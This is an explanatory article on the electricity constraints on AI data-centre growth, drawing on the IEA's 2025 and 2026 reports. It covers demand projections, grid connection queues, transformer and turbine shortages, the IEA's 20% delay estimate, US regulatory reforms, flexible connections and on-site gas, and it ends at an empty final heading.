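# Energy constraints on AI scaling in Thomas Spencer's IEA analysis: grids, supply chains and siting

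## The IEA report and how it projects data-centre growth

AI models are trained and run in data centres, buildings that house servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. A large AI data centre can use as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest ones under construction could use twenty times that. Whether power grids can serve such sites in time now directly affects how fast AI can grow. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body with 32 member countries, published a long report on the subject, *Energy and AI*, in April 2025. *Energy and AI* projects that data centres will more than double their electricity use between 2024 and 2030. It also estimates that congested grids and slow equipment deliveries could delay around 20% of the new capacity expected by 2030.

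### Spencer and the IEA team

Thomas Spencer, a senior energy analyst with a background in power systems and climate policy, leads the IEA's work on energy and AI. According to MWC Barcelona's conference biography, *Thomas Spencer*, he joined the agency in 2021 from the Energy and Resources Institute in New Delhi, where he modelled how India's electricity system could run on rising shares of wind and solar power.

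Spencer and his colleague Siddharth Singh were the report's lead authors and co-ordinators, and Laura Cozzi, the IEA's director for sustainability, technology and outlooks, designed and directed it. Davide D'Ambrosio and Vincent Jacamon led the work on data-centre demand. Rena Kuwahata and Alana Rawlins Bilbao contributed the work on grids, and Ethan Burkley and Darlain Edeme contributed the geospatial analysis. The projections and the 20% estimate are therefore the team's work rather than Spencer's personal forecasts.

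The agency also consulted outside experts and decision-makers at two meetings in December 2024. Its peer reviewers included staff of Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, of grid operators, and of grid-equipment makers such as Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy. These reviewers know the industry's numbers better than almost anyone, but some of their employers would also gain if governments sped up grid building. University researchers and independent specialists read the drafts too.

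Spencer's own public remarks are mostly about timing and local strain. In a conference talk in Eindhoven in late 2025, covered in IO+'s *The energy industry needs to understand more about compute* (2025), he said that data centres cluster near cities, often on grids that are already congested, and take much less time to build than grid infrastructure. He said a site of 100 megawatts (MW) had counted as large five years earlier, while sites of 2,000 MW were now under construction, compared with about 750 MW for an aluminium smelter. He made the same points in remarks published in agendaNi's *AI and global structural demand*, adding that proposed data-centre capacity had grown by 70% in the first three quarters of 2025. Many of those proposals will never be built, but grid companies still have to process them, and Spencer described the result as a co-ordination problem between private developers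 and infrastructure planners.

In Eindhoven, Spencer rejected the more sensational predictions that the world will run out of electricity for AI. He said data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use about 3% in 2030. But in the United States, he said, data centres will use more electricity by 2030 than the steel, chemicals, cement and aluminium industries combined.

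### From servers to terawatt-hours

The IEA's figures use two kinds of unit that are easy to confuse. A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, measures power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the total a site uses over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant load of 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh, a year. One of the 2 GW sites that Spencer mentioned would use about 17.5 TWh a year at full draw. Grid operators worry mainly about gigawatts because their lines and substations have to carry the peak, but the IEA's headline projections are in terawatt-hours.

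"Capacity" also has several meanings. Installed IT capacity covers only the servers, storage and networking equipment. Total installed capacity covers the whole site, including cooling and other auxiliary equipment. Maximum designed capacity is what the building could hold if its owner filled it with servers, which often takes years. A developer's announcement may well refer to maximum designed capacity, and the IEA says that mixing such definitions is one reason published estimates disagree.

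The IEA puts the total installed capacity of data centres, counting whole sites, at around 100 GW in 2024 and around 225 GW in 2030. Data centres used 415 TWh in 2024 and are projected to use 945 TWh in 2030, which correspond to average draws of about 47 GW and 108 GW, a little under half of installed capacity in both years. This rough check shows that nearly all the projected growth comes from more equipment, and from equipment that draws more power, rather than from operators running their sites much harder.

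The team projected that equipment using a bottom-up method from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States, which estimates national or global electricity use by adding up the consumption of the machines that use it.

The IEA team first estimated the number of servers in use. They took forecasts of server shipments up to 2028 from the market-research firm IDC, extended the trend after that, and accounted for old servers being retired. In the Base Case, the IEA's central projection, the stock of servers grows by more than 60% by 2030, and about a third of that increase comes from operators keeping servers longer.

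The next factor is the power of each server, and AI affects the projection mostly through this factor. AI servers usually contain accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units that carry out many calculations in parallel. A server with two accelerators has a rated power below 2 kilowatts (kW), while one with eight can exceed 10 kW. Accelerated servers remain under 10% of all servers in 2030, but their combined capacity grows almost fivefold, while that of conventional servers grows 1.8 times.

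Servers rarely draw their full rated power, so the team also needs a figure for utilisation, the share of available computing in use. This is below 20% on average in small company-run data centres and up to 50% in the "hyperscale" sites of firms like Google and Microsoft. Even when idle, a modern server draws around 35% of its rated power.

The last step adds the rest of the data centre's electricity use. Storage and networking equipment take a modest share. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of cooling and other overhead, is the whole site's electricity use divided by that of its IT equipment. A PUE of 1.29 means that for every kilowatt-hour used by the IT equipment, another 0.29 goes to overhead.

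A simplified example shows how the steps combine. A server rated at 10 kW draws 35% of that power when idle and runs at 50% utilisation. If its draw rises linearly with its workload, it averages 6.75 kW. At a PUE of 1.29, the site needs 8.7 kW to run it, or about 76 MWh a year. A million such servers would use about 76 TWh a year.

Small changes in these inputs have large effects on global electricity use. The IEA expects the average PUE to fall from 1.41 to 1.29 by 2030, which alone would save around 90 TWh a year, more than all of Europe's data centres used in 2024.

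In the Base Case, data-centre electricity use rises from about 415 TWh in 2024 to about 945 TWh in 2030, or roughly 15% a year. Accelerated servers account for almost half of the increase and conventional servers for about a fifth. The rest comes from other IT equipment, cooling and other overhead. The United States adds around 240 TWh and China around 175 TWh, together nearly 80% of the increase, while Europe adds a little over 45 TWh.

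Starting from server shipments filters out much of the speculation, because developers can announce any number of data centres but factories can make only so many servers. However, a global shipment forecast doesn't show whether the substation next to a particular site has spare capacity. IDC's forecasts account for supply constraints in a general way, but the IEA needed a separate analysis for local grids. The 20% figure from that analysis is a share of the additions already in the Base Case.

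The starting point is uncertain too, because very few governments require operators to report their electricity use. Every global figure for past years, including the 415 TWh, is therefore a modelled estimate. Published estimates for a single past year vary widely, although the more careful ones broadly agree with the IEA's. IO+ reported that Spencer told an audience in Eindhoven that "our projections are necessarily short-term", because energy analysts lack the data on future computing demand needed to look further ahead.

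### Four cases

Because so much is unsettled, the IEA set three other cases beside its Base Case. The figures below are those of the 2025 report.

| Case | AI demand and efficiency | Bottlenecks | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Industry forecasts of server shipments, then a continued trend | Current regulation; some supply limits already in the forecasts | about 945 | about 1,200 |
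| Lift-Off | Stronger uptake of AI | Chip supply adapts quickly; freer siting, flexible operation and on-site power ease local limits | over 1,260 | about 1,720 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand as Base, met with less electricity | Similar to Base | about 800 | about 970 |
| Headwinds | Slower uptake, weaker investment | Tighter local limits and supply chains delay construction | about 670 | about 700 |

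In 2030, data centres use over 315 TWh more electricity in the Lift-Off Case than in the Base Case, the equivalent of 36 GW running all year. This gap reflects both fewer bottlenecks and stronger demand for AI, so it does not measure how much AI the bottlenecks will prevent. Similarly, weak demand and slow grids both hold growth down in the Headwinds Case. No pair of cases isolates the effect of power supply, so a figure for that effect has to come from elsewhere in the IEA's work.

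Spencer called the Lift-Off Case "less probable" and treated it as an upper bound. He said the High Efficiency Case was "essentially impossible to calibrate" because of a lack of data on how quickly chips and software will improve.

### The April 2026 update

*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026), which Spencer and Singh again led a year later under the same director, estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year and in line with the earlier projection. This match gives the model some support, but only to a limited extent, because the 2025 figure is itself an estimate and no one has metered the total. The new Base Case projects about 950 TWh for 2030, practically the same as before. That implies growth of about 14% a year from 2025, slightly slower than the growth in 2025.

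The team barely changed its 2030 forecast, though it acknowledged that the industry's plans alone would justify raising it. The largest technology companies had spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned to spend about 75% more in 2026, and developers had proposed a great many data centres. But the obstacles had grown as well: longer waits for grid connections and electrical equipment, a shortage of memory chips, local opposition, and investors' doubts about whether AI will earn back its cost. Within the total, electricity use is shifting towards sites that specialise in AI. Their use rose by 50% in 2025, and the team expects it to reach around 465 TWh in 2030, close to half of the total.

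The other cases moved more. In 2025 the IEA's Lift-Off Case assumed that the supply chain would respond with "minimal inertia". In the 2026 version, bottlenecks ease only over time, as factories expand and regulators speed up connections, so the Lift-Off Case stays closer to the Base Case for the next few years. The Headwinds and High Efficiency cases separate from the Base Case later than before, because investment is strong and power-hungry uses such as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are spreading. After 2030, the team under Spencer and Singh sees more room for demand to exceed expectations, since new factories and grid connections will by then have loosened the physical limits. Kauf (2026), in a set of IEA slides from June titled *Key questions on energy and AI*, repeated that bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains were keeping the outlook to 2030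 close to the 2025 trajectory.

Several of those bottlenecks arise because data centres take less time to build than transmission lines. According to the IEA, a data centre can be operating two to three years after a project starts, and Spencer put the time at 18 to 24 months in his remarks to agendaNi. A new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight years. The difference matters little where the existing grid has spare capacity. But if a site depends on a new line and work on both starts at the same time, a data centre finished in two to three years would wait another one to six years for the line.

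## Grid queues, power lines and transformers: why a fifth of capacity could be late

A data-centre project can lose years before work starts on a transmission line. Its developer must wait in a queue for a grid connection, and the grid company then needs transformers and cables that factories are struggling to supply.

### From application to switch-on

A developer that wants to build a 300 MW data centre asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection, stating how much power the site will need and when. The request joins the connection queue, the list of projects waiting for the operator to study, approve and build their connections. Many developers ask for more power than their sites will draw in the first years.

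Engineers then check whether lines and substations could still carry all the power safely with the new load, and work out which upgrades the project requires. New power plants and batteries need similar studies, so a surge of solar projects can slow down a data centre's application.

If the nearby grid has spare capacity, the remaining work is fairly small, and the developer usually pays for the high-voltage line that links the site to the network. If it doesn't, the project has to wait for upgrades further away, such as a bigger substation or a new transmission line. Utilities must serve customers in their territory, but the IEA notes that they may postpone a connection until they have enough generation and transmission capacity.

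If the study takes one year and a new line another four, which is fast for an advanced economy, the site gets full power five years after the application. A developer that started building the day it applied would have finished the data centre two or three years earlier.

For its 2025 report, the IEA collected these queue times for new data centres:

| Place | Reported time in queue |
|---|---|
| United States | 1–3 years |
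| California | 3 years |
| Northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years |
| Germany | up to 7 years |
| Netherlands | up to 10 years |
| Spain | 3–5 years |
| Italy | under 3 years |
| Dublin | new connections paused until 2030 |
| Japan (Kanto, the region around Tokyo) | over 5 years |
| Malaysia | under 3 years |
| Australia (Queensland) | over 2 years |

The IEA calls these waiting times averages, but several are upper limits, and the agency took them from a mix of trade-press articles, a US government document and its own survey. They are too rough to rank countries by, but they suggest that the wait can vary greatly within one country. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market with over 5 GW installed, the wait can be more than twice the top of the US range.

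The Dublin entry is also out of date. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a review of grid policy in 17 markets by the energy-research firm BloombergNEF, reports that Ireland now requires data centres to bring their own new power generation. Developers must also match 80% of their annual demand with additional renewable energy.

### Why the queues are so long

Some of the waiting comes from grid congestion, which occurs when lines or substations cannot carry all the power that users and generators want to move. When a line is full, the operator typically pays power plants on one side of it to produce less and more expensive plants on the other side, often gas-fired, to produce more. Between 2019 and 2022, the cost of managing congestion tripled in Germany, Great Britain and the United States and rose sixfold in the Netherlands. Costs fell in 2023 because gas became cheaper, but the volume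 of congestion kept growing in Germany and Great Britain. Faster paperwork can't solve this problem because, as the IEA points out, operators cannot approve even priority applications on a congested grid.

Poor queue management adds to the delay. Great Britain's queue contains many stalled power-plant projects that still take up places. Once a grid operator accepts a connection request, it reserves that capacity for the customer and cannot sell it to anyone else, even if the customer doesn't use it. A stalled project can therefore block one that is ready to build.

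Operators also lack staff to process applications, and the industry lacks skilled workers to build the connections. The labour shortage persisted in September 2026, when Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that it was threatening even high-profile projects backed by big technology companies.

Some grid applications are for data centres that nobody will build. Developers who don't know which grid will have power first have good reason to apply in several places and choose later. The extra requests lengthen every queue and make waiting times harder to predict, which encourages other developers to apply in several places too. They can also lead planners to build too much. The European Union's agency for energy regulators estimated that planning for 10% too much demand raises total grid costs by 10%, and other customers often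 pay for it.

Texas is the clearest example, because its grid operator, ERCOT, publishes detailed figures. ERCOT's queue for large loads, about three-quarters of them data centres, stood at 63 GW in December 2024. It had reached 130 GW by April 2025 and over 230 GW by January 2026, as the IEA team reported in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*. Texas's record demand, from all its homes, offices and factories, is 85 GW.

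If data centres still made up three-quarters of the Texas queue in January 2026, they accounted for about 170 GW of requests. In its Base Case, the IEA expects the whole world to add about 125 GW of data-centre capacity between 2024 and 2030. Some of the Texan projects may be meant for the 2030s, but most of that queue cannot turn into data centres this decade. The IEA warns against using project pipelines as forecasts.

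However, a queue full of doubtful projects delays the real ones. ERCOT's engineers have to find out which requests are serious, and the answer for one request affects others because projects in the same area compete for the same lines.

### Power lines and transformers

The longest wait is for a new transmission line, if the operator decides that a project needs one. According to the IEA, a line takes four to eight years in advanced economies and two to four in emerging ones. The caption to the report's chart on this gives "three to six years, or even longer", with no explanation for the difference. Planning permission and construction take up much of that time, and the equipment is also scarce.

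The transformer shortage is the best documented. Transformers raise the voltage of electricity so that lines can carry it over long distances with small losses, and lower it again for users. A large data centre needs them on its own site and in the substations that feed it. Order backlogs at four big manufacturers (Hitachi Energy, Schneider Electric, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova) grew by more than 30% in 2024, after growing by more than 15% in each of the previous two years, so the backlog is at least 70% larger than three years earlier.

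In early 2025, buyers were waiting nearly twice as long for transformers as they had two or three years before. By April 2026 the IEA team put the average lead time at two to three years, about as long as a data centre takes to build. A developer who orders transformers on the first day may therefore lose no time, but waiting for the grid operator's approval could leave a finished building without power. Ordering early is risky, though, because the grid operator's study may show that the site needs different equipment or that the grid cannot serve it for years.

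Prices also reflect this strain. Some power transformers cost 2.6 times as much as before the pandemic, after inflation, and cable prices have nearly doubled in five years. Part of the increase comes from materials such as grain-oriented electrical steel, which makes up about a fifth of a transformer's cost and doubled in price between 2021 and 2023. Data centres also compete for transformers and cables with wind and solar farms and with other new users of electricity.

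Manufacturers are expanding in response, but a new cable factory takes three to four years to build. Imports help in the meantime. World trade in power transformers grew by 80% between 2018 and 2023, and China supplies a quarter of it. The United States imports mainly from Mexico, Europe and South Korea, which exposes American grid companies to trade restrictions as well as manufacturers' backlogs.

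### What the 20% estimate rests on

The IEA team estimated that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for construction by 2030. It examined current congestion, grid policies and connection timelines at the locations of upcoming data centres, then developed several scenarios for how many sites might connect late.

This approach has an advantage over a national average because two data centres of the same size can face very different waits if one is in Northern Virginia and the other is near an underused substation. The IEA found that half the capacity under development in the United States was in markets that already had more than 1 GW, so a method that ignored location would probably miss much of the risk.

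But the published result is hard to check. The IEA gave a single figure rather than a result for each scenario, and it assigned no probabilities to the scenarios. It did not list the projects or say how long the delays would last, so a site that opens six months late may count the same as one that opens six years late. *Global data centre capacity additions in the Base Case* (2025), the IEA's chart of capacity by year, includes the estimate, but its page lists the underlying data as unavailable for download. Outsiders would struggle to rebuild the analysis because, according to the IEA, data on the project pipeline usually require expensive commercial licences.

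The 2025 report is also inconsistent about what the 20% is a share of. The executive summary refers to "planned data centre projects", the main text to capacity planned for construction by 2030, and the chart to the build-out in the Base Case. These can differ widely. If one 1,000 MW site and four 100 MW sites are planned and only the largest is late, the delay affects 20% of the projects but 71% of the capacity. Planned capacity is also much less clearly defined than the Base Case build-out.

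The chart's version is the most useful because its total is known. The Base Case adds roughly 125 GW of whole-site capacity by 2030, and a fifth of that is about 25 GW.

The causes are similarly ambiguous. The section on connection delays attributes the 20% to grid constraints, but a later section attributes it to a combination of scarce components, long lead times for both power plants and lines, and slow permitting. On that reading, grid congestion alone would delay less than 20% of capacity.

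In all these versions, the IEA says the capacity *could* be late if nobody deals with the bottlenecks. It did not predict that a fifth of data centres would be late or that developers would cancel them.

### What has delayed projects since

A proper test of the estimate would compare the promised and actual opening dates of data centres due in 2025 and 2026, and record the reason for each delay. The evidence in the IEA's April 2026 report is less direct. Data centres used about as much electricity in 2025 as the team had projected, which gives no sign of a large worldwide shortfall so far. But the global total could also match the projection if some sites opened late while others filled up faster than expected.

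Grid problems have worsened since the 2025 report, and the team now estimates that waits for connections can reach five to ten years in many jurisdictions. If nothing else had changed, the share of capacity at risk of delay would now be higher than 20%. But governments and grid operators have been changing the rules, and some projects no longer plan to wait for a grid connection.

Several causes of delay have nothing to do with the grid, and the best documented is local opposition. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents helped to block or delay 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a group that tracks such disputes. At the IEA's cost of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt for a cutting-edge AI data centre with its equipment, that sum would buy 2 to 2.5 GW of capacity, or considerably more if the project estimates leave out the servers. That is a large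 amount for a single quarter, although some of the projects lost only a few months while others will never go ahead.

Residents of Northern Virginia have complained about noise from cooling units and backup generators and about the effect of huge buildings on property values. Elsewhere people worry about electricity bills and the environment. Opposition may also lead developers to lose the tax breaks that at least 37 US states offered by late 2025.

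Financing can also hold projects back. The IEA expects data centres to require $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. Technology companies can't pay for all of this from their own funds, so construction depends partly on the willingness of lenders and shareholders to invest. In China, where senior officials have warned against overinvestment, developers have cancelled many projects.

Chip supply also limits growth. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, and memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that factories can make enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, roughly the pace of the Base Case. So even if every grid connection arrived on time, AI data centres could not grow much faster than the Base Case for the next year or so.

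These causes overlap, so it is difficult to attribute a delay to any one of them. If a site's grid connection is due in 2028 and its servers in 2029, a faster connection would not open the site sooner. A developer who blames the grid may also be short of money. A list of late projects would therefore confirm the IEA's estimate only if it also showed that the sites would have opened on time had power been available.

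### Attempts to shorten the queues

Most reforms are meant to remove weak applications or stop them from delaying strong ones. The IEA team describes operators that require larger deposits, proof that a project is ready and progress by fixed dates. Some have replaced "first come, first served" with "first ready, first connected". Others set deadlines for their own studies or publish data showing where the grid has spare capacity.

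The US federal government has pushed for faster grid connections without writing a national rule. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for data centres and other large loads. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026) that FERC had begun work on a national regulation but decided that the usual process would be too inefficient. Another firm, Foley & Lardner, notes in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* that the orders changed no rules by themselves. The orders also do not cover the enormous queue in Texas, which is managed by the grid operator ERCOT.

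Federal power over large loads has limits even where FERC has jurisdiction. PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Northern Virginia, had proposed cutting power to large users during shortages unless they had brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026 (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The commission said the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

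PJM and other operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM wants to study requests from large loads and power plants together in a single year-long review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. This makes sense because a well-placed power plant can reduce the upgrades that a data centre needs. But a quicker study would shorten only the early part of the wait, and a project that needs a new line would still face years of construction afterwards.

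In *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, Patel (2026) counted five sets of reforms by November 19, and they differ by region. The result is a disappointment for developers who had hoped for one fast federal process. Allsup (2026) reported in *Data centers aren’t getting the federal fast lane they hoped for* that the rules were more fragmented than ever by the end of the month.

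There is little evidence yet about which reforms work. BloombergNEF assessed policies on four criteria, including whether they speed up connections, and found most too new to judge. Requirements that a project be "mature" before it can join the queue are easy to introduce and cost serious developers little, but the firm found minimal evidence that strict ones speed up connections. Spain, Germany and Singapore select projects by competition, each with different priorities, which determines who gets scarce capacity first but doesn't add any.

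Financial commitments have the stronger record. When Ohio Power Company introduced special terms for large loads, its pipeline of proposed demand fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW. The IEA had recommended such commitments in 2025: long-term contracts, minimum payments whether or not the customer uses the power, and penalties for pulling out. Similar measures are now spreading across the US. However, Martucci (2026) found in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* that public hostility to data centres, changing state policies and how utilities make their profits were complicating them. Many US utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, which gives them less reason to question inflated demand forecasts.

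The Ohio result shows that asking for money shrinks a queue, but not yet that the remaining 13 GW will connect sooner. Some of the projects that left may have been genuine but had less cash. A similar cut in Texas would still leave about 100 GW of requests, more than the state's record demand. ERCOT is trying a different method there, called Batch Zero, studying many large projects as a group instead of one at a time. As of November 2026, BloombergNEF had seen no evidence that it was helping.

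## Ways round the queue: other sites, flexible demand and on-site gas

A developer who faces a wait of up to seven years in Northern Virginia can instead build where the grid has room, accept a connection that limits its power at peak times, or build its own power plant.

### Moving to other sites

Data centres cluster because operators want cheap and reliable electricity, a large grid connection, land, fast links to the main fibre-optic network, skilled workers and low taxes. *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2025) adds water to the list and notes that fifteen states had about 80% of US data-centre demand in 2023. Few places offer all of this, and those that do become more attractive as they grow, because the first sites draw in more fibre, power lines and trained staff.

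Northern Virginia grew this way. In the 1990s it hosted one of the commercial internet's four original exchange points, which gave it exceptional fibre links. After losing a $1 billion data centre to North Carolina in 2009, Virginia widened its tax exemption for data-centre equipment, which it has since extended to 2035. Local governments sped up approvals, and utilities planned capacity ahead of demand. The area became the world's largest data-centre market only in 2016, and its installed capacity then grew by 20% a year. According to the IEA, more than 3 GW was under development there in early 2025, despite the queue.

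AI could reduce the need to build data centres in such hubs. Many online services must run near their users to limit latency, the delay while data travels through the network. Training a model can happen far from customers because no user is waiting for an answer. Latency also matters little for some inference, the running of finished models. For example, an extra twentieth of a second per message makes little difference to an AI agent that works on a task for an hour.

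In 2025 developers were only partly using their freedom to build elsewhere. The ten largest markets had just over 15% of the capacity under development worldwide. Cheap land, cheap renewable power and tax breaks had drawn very large projects to Las Vegas and El Paso, for example, which had less than 500 MW installed between them. But the large US hubs still had half of the country's capacity under development.

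A year later, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* reported that the old hubs were still growing while new ones formed. It defined a cluster as a group of data centres with at least 500 MW of designed capacity within a radius of 100 km. Existing clusters had around 65% of the capacity under construction worldwide, but only about 55% of the capacity that developers had announced and not yet started. If the announced projects go ahead, new capacity may therefore be more spread out. In Virginia and Ohio, nearly all the new capacity will extend existing clusters, while most of the growth in Texas will form new ones, some near big cities and others close to energy resources.

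The two reports don't establish a trend, because the 500 MW threshold for a cluster is much lower than the threshold for ranking among the world's ten largest markets. Sites are also now so large that a single 600 MW campus may count as a new cluster even if it has no neighbours, so a rising share of capacity in clusters doesn't prove that developers are concentrating on the same congested grids.

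The team also examined 21 very large AI sites in the United States, each designed for between 600 MW and 5 GW. Nineteen were within 65 km of the centre of a city with at least 100,000 people. This is a loose test, since a city of that size can be far from any established hub, but it suggests that even training sites are rarely put in remote places.

The size of AI data centres limits how much they gain by moving elsewhere. Many will use far more power than the city next to them. A grid with 100 MW to spare can connect a conventional data centre quickly, but a 2 GW campus is likely to need new lines or power plants almost anywhere. Popular new locations can also fill up. After Alberta's government set out to attract data centres, developers requested 16 GW of connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator imposed a temporary cap of 1.2 GW.

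### Using less power at peak times

Engineers size a power system for its busiest hours, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. A data centre that cuts its draw in the busiest hours can use that capacity without adding to the peak. Under a flexible connection, the data centre's operator agrees to make these cuts, usually in return for earlier access to the grid.

In its 2025 report, the IEA calculated how much new data centre capacity existing power systems could take if operators sometimes cut their grid demand. It measured peak demand as the top 100 hours over ten years of weather, and counted new data centres as feasible if they did not raise that peak. If operators cut their grid demand 1% of the time, about 88 hours a year, the US system could take up to 70 GW of new data centres. That would cover all the capacity commercial operators add there by 2035 in the IEA's Base Case.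 In China, cuts 0.2% of the time would be enough.

These cuts would be short and mostly partial. A typical period of stress lasts three to five hours, often during a heatwave or a cold spell. In half of the stress hours, the grid could still supply about four-fifths of a data centre's usual power, and in 80% of them it could supply more than half. In the remaining fifth, the site would have to do without at least half of its usual grid power. Over the year, operators would have to do without only 0.3% of their grid electricity. For a site drawing a constant 1 GW, that is about 26 GWh, or an average cut of 300 MW over the 88 hours.

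However, the calculation tests only the peak of the whole system, and the IEA describes no test of local lines or substations. The result suggests that existing power plants could serve the extra load for nearly the whole year, but it doesn't show that the electricity could reach a particular site. A substation in Northern Virginia may be full on a day when the rest of the country has plenty of power. The spare capacity is also likely to be more spread out than the data centres. The IEA warns in a footnote that grids may still need reinforcement and new peak capacity. The 70 GW is therefore a ceiling for this level of flexibility, and local limits could make the real figure much lower.

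The cost depends on how an operator cuts its power use. Postponing work costs nothing if the servers have idle time later to catch up, but AI servers are already busy around 90% of the time. The IEA estimates that an operator that has to buy extra servers to catch up would pay about $700 per MWh shifted. Most of this is the price of the hardware, since AI servers can cost $30,000 per kW and use about 44 MWh per kW if they run continuously for five years, which works out to nearly $700 per MWh.

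That is far above grid prices, which are as low as $60 per MWh for large industrial users in Texas, but an operator would pay it on only 0.3% of its electricity, adding about $2 per MWh to its average cost over the year. Texas wholesale prices also rose above $700 per MWh in every year from 2018 to 2024, and for more than 50 hours in most of them. Pausing work at those times could pay for itself.

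Batteries let an operator use less grid power without interrupting computing. A battery that discharges only about 50 times a year costs roughly as much per MWh as the spare servers. One that discharges around 300 times a year, for example by storing midday solar power for the evening, costs less than $100 per MWh. The lower cost depends on the operator having another regular use for the battery. The two uses can conflict if the battery is empty when the grid comes under stress, although forecasts of extreme weather should usually give the operator time to charge it.

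Other options are more limited. Most data centres have backup generators, but these aren't designed to run as power plants, and noise and air pollution rules often restrict their use. Cooling accounts for 10% to 30% of a site's load, and operators with cold storage, such as tanks of ice, can shift some of that by a few hours.

On-site equipment does much less to shrink a grid connection permanently. In *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, Butt, Fatima and Li (2026) modelled a developer that combines solar panels, batteries and short delays to computing work, and found that it could apply for a connection about 4% to 13% smaller. An AI data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, which leaves few quiet hours for recharging a battery, and the best result came from a site whose demand varied more over the day. With a budget of $10 million, allowing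 5% of the load to be delayed by an hour reduced the battery's size from 15.3 MWh to 4.9 MWh and made the connection slightly smaller. A developer can probably gain more by agreeing to cut its power use deeply in a few hours of the year than by lowering its maximum draw in every hour.

Few operators have tried flexible demand at scale. The IEA cites surveys in which most large operators were willing to pay more for faster access to the grid. But companies that rent out their servers have less control over the work on them, and their contracts may require them to keep capacity free for customers. Compulsory cuts also have legal problems, as PJM found with its rejected plan.

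Grid operators also need data centres to cut their demand in a controlled way. After a fault on a transmission line in the eastern United States, many data centres switched to backup power at the same time. Such a sudden loss of demand can disturb the grid's voltage and frequency. Agreed cuts, with a warning and a gradual return to full power, would avoid much of this risk.

### Building gas plants on site

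On-site generation can let data centres avoid the connection queue. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the IEA team counted over 100 GW of planned gas-fired capacity meant to supply data centres directly, only around 13 GW of it outside the United States. Some developers want to rely on these plants permanently, while others plan to use them only until the grid connection arrives. The largest project so far, in Tennessee, deployed more than 400 MW of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025 and scaled them down once it had a 150 MW grid connection.

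A data centre that leaves the grid can't rely on the grid's other power plants for backup. Operators typically want power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available only 85% to 95% of the year because of breakdowns and maintenance, so the site needs spare turbines.

Suppose a 1 GW site has ten turbines of 100 MW, each available 95% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten are available only about 60% of the time. Three spare turbines would reduce shortages to about 27 hours a year, and five would reduce them to around half an hour. In its own analysis, the IEA concludes that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines or more. Even then, one broken gas pipeline could stop every turbine at once, so the site may also need diesel generators or stored fuel.

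Rapid swings in demand are a separate problem. The chips in a training cluster work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. In one documented case, part of an AI data centre went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. Aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines and popular because they respond quickly, take about five minutes to reach full output from a standstill and can then change output by about half their capacity per minute. Adding turbines would not solve the problem, so operators absorb the swings with batteries and capacitors. The IEA team expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of longer-duration batteries by 2030, up from about 5 GW today, and those batteries could also support flexible connections.

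The spare turbines make on-site power expensive. Even with cheap gas and very reliable turbines, it costs more than grid electricity in much of the United States. If the turbines are available only 85% of the time, the cost rises to $180 to $220 per MWh. Gas is about three times as expensive in Europe, where on-site power would cost roughly $190 to $300 per MWh, compared with the $150 that industrial users in the European Union pay on average. This largely explains why the projects are concentrated in the United States.

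Turbines are also hard to get, with deliveries taking around five years. Orders for turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. But the IEA reports that US buyers ordered about 54 GW of turbines that year, and only around 10% of this was to supply data centres directly. Another 24 GW was for states with high or fast-growing data-centre demand, where utilities may be preparing for it. Buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of the world's orders, mostly for reasons unrelated to data centres.

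These shares imply that buyers ordered roughly 130 GW worldwide in 2025. The leading manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year, so a single year's orders would take them more than two years to fill. A developer that orders turbines in late 2026 may not receive them until late 2031, and by then its grid connection might be ready anyway. On-site gas therefore saves more time for companies that ordered early.

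Few of the planned plants are close to running. The IEA team used satellite images to track 63 of them, with a combined capacity of 50 GW. By February 2026, developers had started clearing land or putting up buildings for about one-fifth of this capacity, up from 7% a year earlier. About 5% was complete, and site preparation had not begun for three-quarters.

The team expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity worldwide by 2030. Because some of the turbines would be spares, this capacity would serve 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand. Even 20 GW is less than the roughly 25 GW at risk of delay under the IEA's 20% estimate. The comparison also overstates how much gas would reduce delays, because some of these plants will serve sites that would have had grid power on time.

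### What a faster start is worth

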